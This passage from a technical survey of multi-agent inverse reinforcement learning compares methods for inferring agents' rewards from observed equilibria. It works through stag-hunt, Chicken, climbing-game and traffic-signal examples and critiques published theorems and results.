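Freihaut and Ramponi propose a smaller set, containing only the rewards under which every Nash equilibrium of the true game remains one. (Both versions of their paper print a strict inequality in this definition too, where only a weak one makes sense.) For the hunters, this adds two conditions to the one from both-Stag. Both-Hare requires $R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Hare}) \ge R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Hare})$, and the mixed equilibrium, with Stag three times in four, requires

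$$3\,\big[R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag}) - R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag})\big] = R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Hare}) - R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

Under these conditions, unless both sides of the equation are zero, Stag is the better action exactly when the partner plays it more than three times in four, as in the true game. An observer who knows every payoff except $h$ can substitute them into the equation to get $3(4-h) = h$, so $h = 3$. If both sides are zero, however, the hunter is always indifferent, and if that holds for both hunters, every joint strategy is an equilibrium. Rewards in the smaller set therefore preserve the true equilibria but can add new ones.

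The larger obstacle is that an observer rarely has the list of equilibria that the definition requires. Computing the list requires the true rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. Freihaut and Ramponi note that even with known rewards, finding a single Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general Markov games. Watching groups play may not supply the full list either, because they may never play some equilibria. In the village where half the pairs hunt stag and half hunt hare, an observer who tells the pairs apart sees both pure equilibria and can infer that the hunters want to coordinate. But the observer can't infer how sure a hunter must be that the partner will choose Stag before choosing it too, which the mixed equilibrium would have shown.

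Freihaut and Ramponi's preferred remedy is to assume that demonstrators are noisy and try each action occasionally. Every payoff then enters the constraints, though only through averages.

### One inverse problem per agent

Fu and colleagues ask what an algorithm can still guarantee given a single observed equilibrium. Their method, the inverse equilibrium single-agent reduction (IESAR), performs the conditional inversion described earlier by running a single-agent IRL algorithm once for each agent.

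The guarantees depend on a condition called utility matching. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. An IRL algorithm, together with the reinforcement learning algorithm that optimizes its output, is $\varepsilon$-utility matching if every policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for the inferred reward satisfies

$$\big|J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(\pi^E)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } R \text{ in a given class.}$$

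The learned policy must earn about as much as the demonstrator whichever of those rewards is the true one. A reward of zero generally fails this test. The inferred reward in Freihaut and Ramponi's matching game also fails, because it ties $a_2$ with $a_1$ against a partner who plays $a_1$, while the true reward makes $a_2$ far worse.

Fu and colleagues' first theorem holds in any Markov game. If the algorithms are $\varepsilon$-utility matching, the observed joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the inferred rewards, meaning that no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. The proof applies utility matching to the inferred reward itself, which shows that the best response under that reward can earn at most $\varepsilon$ more than the observed policy.

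That theorem shows that the demonstrations make sense under the inferred rewards. The second theorem bounds the learned policy's regret under the true rewards. In a normal-form game with $N$ agents, and with a reward class broad enough to include any reward an agent might face from any opponents, the learned joint policy has at most $2N\varepsilon$ more regret than the demonstrators' policy under every reward in the class. Waugh and colleagues call this kind of property strong rationality. So if the demonstrators played an exact Nash equilibrium, the learned policy is a $2N\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true game.

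To prove this, Fu and colleagues replace the learned policies with the observed ones, one agent at a time. Each replacement changes an agent's return by at most $\varepsilon$, and the changes add up to less than $2N\varepsilon$. The proof requires utility matching to hold for each agent whatever the others do. It does in a normal-form game, because other players can only change an agent's payoffs, and the reward class already covers every such change. In most Markov games, other players also affect which states the agent reaches. A policy that matches the demonstrator's return on a clear road may not match it once another driver has caused a jam, so the second theorem covers only normal-form games.

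In Markov games, estimating the agents' policies adds further error. If the estimate of each agent's policy is wrong by at most $c$ in total variation distance, and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, the utility-matching error grows by up to $2 r_{\max} N c/(1-\gamma)^2$. With two agents, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an estimation error of one percentage point can add 4 to the bound, while an agent's total discounted reward is at most 10.

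IESAR can still do well where the second theorem does not apply. Fu and colleagues tested it on Keep-Away, a Markov game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. The largest gain from deviating was about 0.07 for the learned policies, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random play. They judged IESAR roughly equivalent to direct imitation and to the adversarial method of Song and colleagues, for which the largest gain was about 0.03. But the first agent's average return fell from −3.84 with the demonstrators to −6.50 with IESAR, and it did not fall this way with the other two methods. Fu and colleagues also estimated the gains from deviating with a numerical search for better policies, which can miss some.

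These guarantees are consistent with Freihaut and Ramponi's result. Their learner solves the whole inferred game afresh and may reach any of its equilibria, whereas IESAR computes each agent's new policy against the other agents' observed policies. The single-agent step in IESAR also infers a reward that does not depend on the other agents' actions. In a normal-form game, this amounts to copying the payoffs against the observed opponents into every column of the table. In the hunters' case, the observer would suppose that a stag is worth just as much to a hunter who waits alone. This reward rules out an equilibrium in which both hunters sleep, but it also gives neither hunter any reason to care what the other does.

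### Chicken without the conflict

Fu and colleagues showed the consequences in the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a junction, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 1 and the other −1. If both go straight, they crash and get −10 each. (The paper's payoff table swaps the 1 and the −1, contrary to its own description of the game. With the swapped payoffs, the demonstrated outcome would not be an equilibrium.)

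In the demonstrations, the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. IESAR inferred the payoffs below. The true payoffs are in brackets, first against a driver who swerves, then against one who goes straight.

| Driver | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.255 (0, −1) | −0.245 (1, −10) |
| Second | −0.233 (0, −1) | 0.267 (1, −10) |

The behaviour computed from these payoffs matches the demonstrations exactly and has zero regret in the true game, but the payoffs are badly wrong about what the drivers want. Each driver actually wants the other to swerve, whereas in the inferred game the first driver likes swerving and the second likes going straight, so both get their favourite outcome. The inferred game also lacks the equilibrium in which the drivers swap roles.

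The error matters as soon as either driver meets someone new. Against a driver who swerves, the first driver would actually go straight, getting 1 instead of 0, but the inferred payoffs predict another swerve. Against a driver who goes straight, the second driver would actually swerve and lose 1, but the inferred payoffs predict that the second driver goes straight and crashes.

Part of this result comes from Fu and colleagues allowing only rewards that ignore the other driver's action. A richer class of rewards could represent the conflict, but the demonstrations would not favor a reward that does. The first driver never met a driver who swerved, so any payoffs for that encounter fit the data. Fu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations of a second or third equilibrium would help.

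### Rewards for play against anyone

To say what the inferred payoffs in Chicken lack, Fu and colleagues define player-agnostic rationality. Inferred rewards $\hat R$ are $\varepsilon$-player-agnostic if, for every agent $i$ and every possible $\pi_{-i}$,

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i} \hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \max_{\pi_i} R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big| < \varepsilon,$$

where $R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s expected return under the true reward. The inferred reward must give the right value for the best the agent can do against anyone, including opponents it never met in the demonstrations. The payoffs inferred in Chicken fail badly. Against a driver who goes straight, the second driver can truly do no better than −1, but the inferred payoffs put the best result at 0.267, so $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1.267.

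The definition compares the values of the best replies but doesn't check that the replies are the same. If an observer added 10 to all of a hunter's payoffs, every prediction about the hunter's choices would stay correct, but the reward would fail the test for any $\varepsilon$ up to 10. Swapping the payoffs of Stag and Hare reverses every strict preference between the two actions, yet the reward passes perfectly because the best achievable value against any partner stays the same. In this case the demonstrations rule out the swapped payoffs, because they show the hunter playing Stag with a partner who always plays Stag, and a hunter with the swapped payoffs would choose Hare.

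Fu and colleagues describe two ways of getting closer to player-agnostic rewards. One is to restrict the reward class until each equilibrium corresponds to only one reward in it, as they did with bidders' valuations in the auctions. Even a severe restriction can fail to achieve this, as in the stag hunt with only $h$ unknown.

The other way is to watch the same agent with different opponents. Suppose the observer, who again knows every payoff except $h$, sees a hunter choose Hare with a partner who plays Stag 60% of the time, and choose Stag with a partner who plays it 90% of the time. If each choice is a best response, the first implies $h \ge 2.4$ and the second implies $h \le 3.6$. The observer needs to know how often each partner plays Stag, but doesn't need to assume that either pair is in equilibrium.

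## Treating the agents as one team

An observer who can watch a hunter with only one partner might assume that the two hunters are a team. If they always do what is best for the team, the inverse problem again has a single decision-maker. But researchers use "cooperation" to mean at least four different things, and only two of them determine which equilibrium the demonstrators play.

### Four meanings of cooperation

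Under central control, one decision-maker picks the joint action with the highest weighted sum of the agents' long-run rewards. The agents' separate incentives no longer matter, and the choice of equilibrium matters only if several joint actions tie. *Guaranteed cost structured control in infinite-horizon linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (2026) notes that any such optimum is Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off.

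Agents who share one reward still choose separately. Suppose the two hunters pool their catch and each cares only about the total. With $h = 3$, they get 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they hunt different animals. Both-Stag and Both-Hare are both equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone cuts the total to 3. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes the general point that a game with one shared payoff is a Markov decision process for a central planner, but not for agents who learn independently.

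*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses the climbing game as a test. The game shows how hard a shared reward can be to maximize. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both get the number in that cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Centre | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Bottom | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a partner who picks at random, the row player's best choice is Top and the column player's is Right, which together give a reward of 5. The column player can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to Middle, after which the row player can raise it to 7 by switching to Centre. At that point neither can gain by switching alone, although Bottom and Left would give both players 11.

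We can instead assume that the agents play the utilitarian Nash equilibrium, the one with the highest total payoff. A controller would not always choose this equilibrium. Suppose a hunter who takes hares while the partner waits for the stag gets 5 instead of 3. A controller would still choose both-Stag, for a total of 8. But each hunter would abandon both-Stag to get 5 instead of 4, so both-Hare is the only equilibrium.

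*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses centralized training with decentralized execution: the networks that estimate values may use every agent's observations and actions during learning, but each deployed agent acts on its own observations without communicating. This scheme does not select an equilibrium. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with a stag hunt in which a hunter who takes hares gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also takes hares. Early in training the agents act almost at random, so Stag earns 2 on average and Hare earns 2.5. Each agent drifts towards Hare, which makes Stag even less attractive to the other. The three researchers report that several leading algorithms are prone to end in the worse equilibrium for this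 reason.

Their own algorithm trains each agent as if the others will do whatever is best for that agent, so Stag is worth 4 and Hare 3 from the start. The algorithm reached the best equilibrium in all 21 types of two-by-two game in which the players agree on the best outcome. It works because it adds this selection rule to centralized training. An observer who knows only that the demonstrators trained together therefore cannot assume that they found the team's best equilibrium.

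| Assumption about the hunters | Settles the equilibrium? | Both-Stag observed | Both-Hare observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller maximizes their total payoff | Yes, up to ties | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |
| They share one reward, the total catch | No | $h \le 8$ | $h \ge 0$ |
| They play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Yes, up to ties | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |
| They trained together but act separately | No | No bound | No bound |

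### A controller for traffic signals

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume central control. They measure success by average reward per time step, with no discounting. Let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s reward in each state and $\rho_i$ its average reward per step under the observed behaviour. The controller weighs the agents' above-average rewards by their importance $w_i$:

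$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,(r_i - \rho_i).$$

Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed joint actions, and $P_a$ the matrix when the agents take the joint action $a$ instead. The long-run value of each state is $(I - P_\pi)^{-1}\theta$, and the observed behaviour is optimal for the controller if, for every alternative $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - P_\pi)^{-1}\theta \ge 0.$$

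In other words, the states that follow the observed joint action must be at least as valuable, on average, as those that follow any other joint action. The immediate reward cancels because it depends only on the current state. To apply the condition to the hunters, we treat each day's outcome as a state whose reward is the catch. Both-Stag play then requires $8 \ge 2h$, the same bound as before.

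The inverse in this formula does not exist, because the rows of $P_\pi$ sum to one. Natarajan and colleagues therefore multiply $P_\pi$ by a number slightly below 1, which has the same effect as light discounting. To avoid a reward of zero, they adapt Ng and Russell's heuristic. They maximize the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the observed joint action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards.

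These constraints involve only the weighted sum $\theta$, so the demonstrations cannot show how the total is divided among the agents. A controller with equal weights would send the hunters after the stag even if one of them received all 8 and the other nothing.

In the main test, four traffic signals controlled four intersections, two of them near a highway. Each signal had 81 states, one for each combination of low, medium or high traffic in four directions of flow. This made about 43 million joint states, too many for a single optimization, so Natarajan and colleagues gave the signals equal weights and solved a separate problem for each one. The inference therefore no longer involved a controller. There was no controller in the demonstrations either, because each signal followed a hand-written list of priorities for its own intersection. Natarajan and colleagues describe this behaviour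 as uncoordinated in their abstract.

The learned policy grew more similar to the demonstrations as the number of training examples rose to about 8,000. With more examples, it began to differ from them and controlled traffic better. The number of waiting vehicles stayed nearly constant under the learned policy but rose sharply under the priority lists. The test shows that the inferred rewards were useful for controlling traffic. It cannot establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that their method had learned the correct reward, because nobody derived the priority lists from a reward.

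A smaller experiment in the workshop version of their paper fits the theory better. A hand-written central controller steered agents to the middle of a five-by-five grid, and the inferred values were highest there and fell towards the edges.

### Five versions of the two-player problem

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling define five inverse problems, each with a different assumption about what the two players are doing. The table gives the one-shot definitions and their implications for $h$.

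| Formulation | What the observed play must be | Both-Stag observed | Both-Hare observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | The joint action with the highest total payoff | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives each player its highest payoff in the whole game | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither player is hurt if the other changes action | Impossible | $h \ge 0$ |
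| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | $h \le 4$ | $h \ge 4$ |

Four of the five give the same bounds here, but they can differ in other games. Suppose a hunter who takes hares while the other hunts stag gets a reward of 5. The cooperative strategy is then for both hunters to hunt stag, while in each of the two utilitarian equilibria both hunters take hares. No coordination equilibrium exists, because each hunter gets the highest reward by taking hares while the other hunts stag.

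For a game with many states, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be player $i$'s value if the players take the joint action $a$ once in state $s$ and then return to the observed policy $\pi$. The observer knows that policy, so $Q_i$ is a linear function of the unknown rewards. A cooperative strategy requires, for every state and joint action,

$$Q_1(s,\pi(s)) + Q_2(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a).$$

In a coordination equilibrium, the same inequality must hold for each player separately. In an adversarial equilibrium, a player cannot gain by changing its own action and cannot lose when the other player changes its action.

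Lin and colleagues treat these three kinds of play as unique for given rewards, but only the payoffs are unique. For the cooperative strategy, only the total payoff is. In the penalty game, another test in the 2020 benchmark, two outcomes each give both players 10, the most they can get, so both outcomes are coordination equilibria. Players who aim for different equilibria can receive a penalty as large as −100.

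Lin and colleagues assume the equilibrium is unique, so they can give the observed behaviour a probability of 1 under any reward that satisfies the linear conditions and 0 under any other. With a bell-shaped prior over rewards, the most probable reward is the one that satisfies the conditions and is closest to the prior mean. Because a reward of zero always satisfies the conditions, an observer whose prior mean is zero would infer a reward of zero, so the prior has to contain real information about the game.

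The two utilitarian problems are harder. Linear conditions can establish that the observed play is an equilibrium, but nobody knows linear conditions that make it the best one, since this involves comparing it with every other equilibrium under the candidate rewards. Lin and colleagues choose among the admissible rewards by maximizing

$$\sum_s \Big[V(s) - \kappa\,\big(y(s) - V(s)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\lVert r \rVert_1,$$

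where $V(s)$ is the total value of the observed play and $y(s)$ is at least as large as both $V(s)$ and the total value of any joint action taken once. The constant $\kappa$ penalizes rewards under which the players could do much better by deviating together, and $\beta$ penalizes large rewards. Lin and colleagues justify this with a theorem that, for given rewards, the utilitarian equilibrium leaves less room for cooperative improvement than other equilibria. The program uses the idea differently, to compare rewards for a given equilibrium, so it can still choose a reward under which some other equilibrium is better.

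Lin and colleagues tested four of the formulations on the two grid worlds described earlier, with demonstrators who followed the solution concept that each formulation assumes. They tested the adversarial formulation on simulated soccer. The average normalized error was about 0.001 or less for the cooperative strategy and 0.026 for coordination equilibrium. The older method that assumes only a Nash equilibrium had errors of about 0.10 and 0.08. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations were exact and that they used strong prior information.

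The results also depended on seeing the complete policy. The first grid world has 72 states. Replacing the players' strategies with random play in one state raised the utilitarian Nash formulation's error from 0 to 0.052, and doing so in ten states raised it to 0.116. The older method's error was lower, at 0.104, when it had the complete policy.

### When the assumption is reasonable

Assuming the agents are a team is best justified when someone designed them as one. If one company wrote a single planner for all its warehouse robots, they really do have a central controller, and an observer who analysed them as rivals would be ignoring known facts.

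Treating agents as one team may also be reasonable when they can talk before they act. In the stag hunt with $h = 3$, a hunter who plans to take hares gets 3 whatever the partner does, so they have no reason to lie about the plan. Talk is less convincing in Christianos and colleagues' version, where a hare hunter earns more when the partner hunts stag. Even a hunter who plans to take hares then has a reason to promise to hunt stag.

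Treating the agents as one team also simplifies computation, because the observer solves an ordinary decision problem over joint actions and never has to search for an equilibrium. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, and four traffic signals with four actions each already have 256.

Team inference may also tolerate noise better. Bergerson describes simulations of a game in which two players balance a ball on a beam. Inference from cooperative play was robust to noisy measurements, while the versions that assumed Nash equilibria deteriorated when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 20 decibels.

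### Hunters who both choose hare

Lin and colleagues give the stag hunt as a typical setting for coordination equilibrium, with both-Stag as the example. Suppose instead that the hunters are stuck in both-Hare because neither trusts the other to turn up. An analyst who assumes a cooperative strategy or a coordination equilibrium would infer $h \ge 4$ and mistake their failure to coordinate for a liking for hare.

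An accurate prior does not prevent the mistake. Suppose the observer's prior for $h$ has a mean of 3, the true value. The closest value that satisfies the team conditions is 4, so the method moves the estimate from 3 to 4. The estimate would have stayed at 3 if the observer had assumed only a Nash equilibrium, or had used the adversarial formulation, even though these hunters are not adversaries.

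The program for utilitarian equilibria does no better, because no choice of penalties makes it single out the true value, $h = 3$. When both agents play Hare and $h$ is the only unknown, the program's objective is linear in $h$ from 0 to 4 and again above 4. Unless there is a tie, the program therefore returns 0, 4 or the largest value the observer allows, depending on how heavily it penalizes large rewards.

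This error defeats the purpose of a central controller, which is to help agents coordinate. A controller using $h = 5$ would keep both hunters on hares, for an actual total of 6 a day. With the correct value, it would send both after the stag, for a total of 8. The learned traffic policy could improve on its demonstrators because its designers did not assume that the four signals were already doing what was best for the whole network.

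### Measuring altruism instead of assuming it

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the degree of cooperation something to infer. Each agent has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism level $\alpha_i$. In a group of $n$ agents it acts on the combined reward

$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

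An agent with $\alpha_i = 0$ is selfish, and one with a negative $\alpha_i$ wants others to do badly. If every agent has $\alpha_i = n-1$, they all have the same combined reward, which makes them a team in the shared-reward sense. If every agent has $\alpha_i = -1$, the combined rewards add up to zero.

The same idea shows why altruism is hard to separate from other motives in the stag hunt. Suppose each hunter adds $\alpha$ times the partner's payoff to their own. Both-Stag is an equilibrium if $h \le 4(1+\alpha)$. Selfish hunters who pursue the stag must value hares at 4 or less, but hunters with $\alpha = 0.5$ might value them at up to 6. Both-Hare is an equilibrium for any $h \ge 0$, however altruistic the hunters are, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone doesn't change the partner's payoff.

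Villin and Dimitrakakis address this by observing the agents in different groups. For example, if there are three agents and the games have two players, an observer can watch three pairs. They assume that agents play a QRE, and their main theorem requires the observer to see every agent in two groups whose other members affect the environment differently enough. They claim that the observer can then identify altruism levels exactly and intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

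The theorem as printed is too strong. Its formal condition holds automatically in a game with a single state, but in such a game an agent's action has no effect on the other agents' intrinsic rewards. The agent's altruism therefore never influences what it does, and can't be inferred however many groups are observed. Altruism can show in behavior only if agents can change the situations that others face.

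Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two ways to infer the reward. The first computes a QRE for each candidate reward, which is forward solving. The second estimates the agents' policies, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response to the others. Its best variant never solves the game, so it is a form of conditional inversion.

They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. The best variant had an altruism error of 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with data from one. Forward solving had an error of 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one, so a single group was nearly enough for it when the demonstrators actually played a QRE. It became less reliable with four players. The inverse Q-learning method described earlier had an error of 0.855, although Villin and Dimitrakakis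 gave it data from only one group.

In a second test, simulated chefs with slightly antisocial preferences worked in pairs in a kitchen based on the game Overcooked. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. They measured error by comparing how well a chef did with each partner to how well the chef would have done if the partner had known the true rewards. The error was 0.025 with demonstrations from all three pairs and 0.330 with demonstrations from one. With rewards from inverse Q-learning, the error was 0.450, and raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made the chef do worse.

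### Recent methods for cooperative demonstrators

Newer methods often keep the team structure but don't require the team to have found its best equilibrium. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) learns a value function for each agent from local information and combines these into a joint value function during training. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) allows a mixture of cooperative and competitive motives. Its tests include Overcooked, a standard cooperative benchmark, and the paper cautions that expert demonstrations may contain different equilibria even there.

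Engineers who design a team of agents may already know its reward. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes the team's reward as given, so there is no risk of inferring the wrong preferences. It uses demonstrations only to make a difficult task learnable, for example when rewards are sparse.

*MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recorded behaviour alone. Each agent has its own weights on a shared set of reward features. The method compares each observed joint action with alternatives in which only one agent acts differently. For hunters in both-Hare, it compares $h$ with the 0 that a hunter would get by going after the stag alone. It never compares $h$ with the 4 from hunting stag together, so the observed behaviour does not imply, under this method, that the hunters prefer hares to a shared stag.

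## Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

Checking only deviations by one agent at a time leaves many joint behaviours admissible. Waugh and colleagues narrow them down with the regret condition and the entropy rule mentioned earlier.

### No more regret than the demonstrators

The method applies to normal-form games in which every outcome has measurable features for each player, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use. A player's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of that player's features. The weights $w$ are unknown and the same for all players, but an outcome's features can differ from player to player.

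Let $\sigma$ be the distribution from which the mediator draws the joint action $a$. A switch $f$ is a plan such as "play Hare whenever the mediator recommends Stag". Player $i$'s expected regret for not having followed the plan is

$$r_f(\sigma,w) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

Let $R(\sigma,w)$ be the largest such regret over all players and switches, or zero if none is positive. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium under $w$ exactly when $R(\sigma,w)=0$.

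If $\tilde\sigma$ is the demonstrated distribution and $\hat\sigma$ the predicted one, strong rationality requires

$$R(\hat\sigma,w) \le R(\tilde\sigma,w) \quad\text{for every } w.$$

The condition covers every $w$ because the observer doesn't know the true one. If a prediction fails for some weights, players with those weights would prefer the demonstrated behaviour, and the observer can't rule out that the players have them. The condition also works with imperfect demonstrators, since the predicted behaviour can have as much regret as theirs did.

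Regret is linear in $w$, so strong rationality can be tested without checking infinitely many weights one by one. Each switch changes a player's features by an average amount, a vector with one entry per feature. Waugh and colleagues prove that strong rationality holds exactly when every such vector for the prediction is a weighted average of the vectors for the demonstrations. They call the set of predictions that satisfy this condition the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, which is convex and always contains the demonstrated behaviour.

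The size of the polytope depends on the features. Suppose the hunters always play both-Stag, and the observer treats the values of a share of stag and a hare as two unknown weights. Only both-Stag then satisfies the condition, because any other behavior would cause regret under some weights that give the demonstrators none. If a share of stag and a hare were worth the same, a hunter who ever waited alone for a stag would have regret. If the hunters disliked hares, those who took hares would have regret.

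Now suppose the observer already knows that the values are 4 and 3. The demonstrators have no regret, so the condition only requires the prediction to have no regret, and every correlated equilibrium satisfies it. Knowing more about the payoffs makes the demonstrations less useful for telling which equilibrium the hunters play.

### The most spread-out equilibrium of the hunting game

With the payoffs known, entropy makes the choice alone. The entropy of a distribution is

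$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_a \sigma(a)\ln\sigma(a),$$

and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the hunters that would mean a probability of 1/4 for each of the four outcomes. A hunter whom the mediator sends after the stag would then find the partner there half the time, and would earn 2 on average instead of 3 from hares. That hunter would disobey. A hunter sent after hares would obey, since hares earn 3 and the stag would earn 2.

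So the constraint on a hunter told to hunt stag is the one that binds. It requires both-Stag to be at least three times as likely as that hunter waiting alone. If each mismatch has probability $m$, both-Stag has probability $3m$ and both-Hare has the remaining $1-5m$. Maximizing entropy over $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{1}{5+3^{3/5}} \approx 0.144,$$

so both-Stag has a probability of about 0.433 and both-Hare about 0.279.

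Because the constraint binds, when a hunter is told to hunt stag, the partner also hunts stag exactly three times in four, so the hunter earns 3 on average, the same as from hares. Each hunter therefore averages 3 overall and would do just as well without the mediator by always hunting hares. The hunters would produce the same distribution by playing the mixed Nash equilibrium on 77% of days and both-Hare on the other 23%.

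### Computing the prediction

Waugh and colleagues solve the dual of their optimization problem, which has one vector of multipliers $\lambda_f$ for each switch. The solution has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_f \lambda_f\cdot r_f(a)\Big),$$

where $r_f(a)$ is the change in features that the switch would bring at outcome $a$. Outcomes that players would regret get a low probability. In the hunting game, with the payoff as the single feature, the multiplier is $(\ln 3)/5 \approx 0.22$ for each hunter's switch from Stag to Hare and zero for the reverse. At both-Stag, each hunter would lose 1 by switching, so this outcome gets a weight of $e^{0.44} \approx 1.55$. A lone stag hunter would gain 3, so each mismatch gets $e^{-0.66} \approx 0.52$. Both-Hare gets 1. Dividing by the total gives the probabilities above.

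When the demonstrations matter, the algorithm finds the multipliers by gradient descent. For each switch, the gradient is the demonstrated regret vector that is worst under the current multipliers, minus the predicted regret vector. The algorithm adjusts the multipliers, recomputes the prediction and repeats.

Waugh and colleagues interpret the multipliers as utility weights and average them into one estimate of $w$. This estimate depends on the entropy rule, because an incentive that doesn't constrain the most spread-out distribution adds nothing to the estimate. For instance, the hunters' incentive to switch from hares to the stag has a multiplier of zero.

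The method needs few observations because it uses the demonstrations only through average regrets. Let $|\Phi|$ be the number of switches, $K$ the number of features and $\Delta$ the largest change in a feature that any switch can bring. With

$$M \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\Phi|K}{\delta}$$

independent observations, the demonstrated regret exceeds the regret of the underlying behaviour by at most $\epsilon\Delta\lVert w\rVert_1$, for all weights at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Seven drivers with four routes each have 84 switches between routes. With four features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of outcomes but add fewer than 30 observations to the bound. The guarantee covers only regret, so it doesn't ensure that the prediction is close to the equilibrium the drivers actually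 follow.

### Seven drivers going home

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on a routing game with 16,384 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. They followed a correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest total welfare, which is close to Lin and colleagues' utilitarian correlated equilibrium. Because the drivers did not follow the maximum-entropy rule, this was a fairer test than one in which the method and the data share an assumption.

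The maximum-entropy method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. With little data, it beat a direct estimate of the outcome frequencies, a logistic model based on the outcomes' features, and single-agent maximum-entropy inference run separately for each driver. The direct estimate overtook it only after about 10,000 observations.

The researchers then changed the game and predicted the drivers' behaviour without new demonstrations. They allowed some violation of the regret condition, with a penalty. The table gives each method's log-loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the method assigned to what happened. Lower values are better.

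| Change to the game | Logistic model | Maximum-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Additional driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

In every game, the paper reports a loss of about 2.7 for the true behaviour and about 6.8 for a uniform prediction. But with natural logarithms, its formula gives a loss of 9.7 for a uniform prediction over 16,384 outcomes, and more with an additional driver. The ranking of the two methods is therefore easier to trust than the scale of the losses.

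### Entropy as caution and entropy as a claim about people

Waugh and colleagues justify maximum entropy as a way to limit the damage from a wrong prediction. Of all strongly rational predictions, the maximum-entropy one has the smallest worst-case log-loss when the true behaviour can be any strongly rational one. In the hunting game with known payoffs, its expected loss is at most 1.277 whichever correlated equilibrium the hunters follow, while a uniform prediction over the four outcomes always has a loss of 1.386. An observer who was certain of both-Stag would have zero loss if the pair always hunts stag, but infinite loss if the pair always hunts hare. Used this way, maximum entropy reflects the observer's ignorance and is not an assumption about what the hunters do.

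Maximum entropy becomes a selection rule if the observer assumes that the hunters actually reach the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Real hunters with a settled convention would make the same choice every day, whereas in this equilibrium one of them waits alone on 29% of days. The equilibrium also responds oddly to the value of hares.

| Value of a hare | Both-Stag | Each mismatch | Both-Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
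| 1 | 0.279 | 0.144 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.144 | 0.279 |

When hares are worth 1, a hunter will go after the stag even if there is only a small chance that the partner will too. The binding constraint is therefore on a hunter told to take hares, who must be fairly sure that the partner will do the same, so both-Hare has to be likely relative to the mismatches. When hares are worth 3, the binding constraint is on a hunter told to go after the stag, so both-Stag has to be likely relative to the mismatches.

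An observer who takes this equilibrium as a description of behaviour will therefore infer the opposite of what the hunters' choices suggest. Suppose the observer knows that $h$ lies between 0 and 4 and chooses the value that makes the data most probable. If both hunters play Stag every day, the estimate is about 3.8, so the observer concludes that they value hares highly even though they never hunt them. If both play Hare every day, the estimate is about 0.2.

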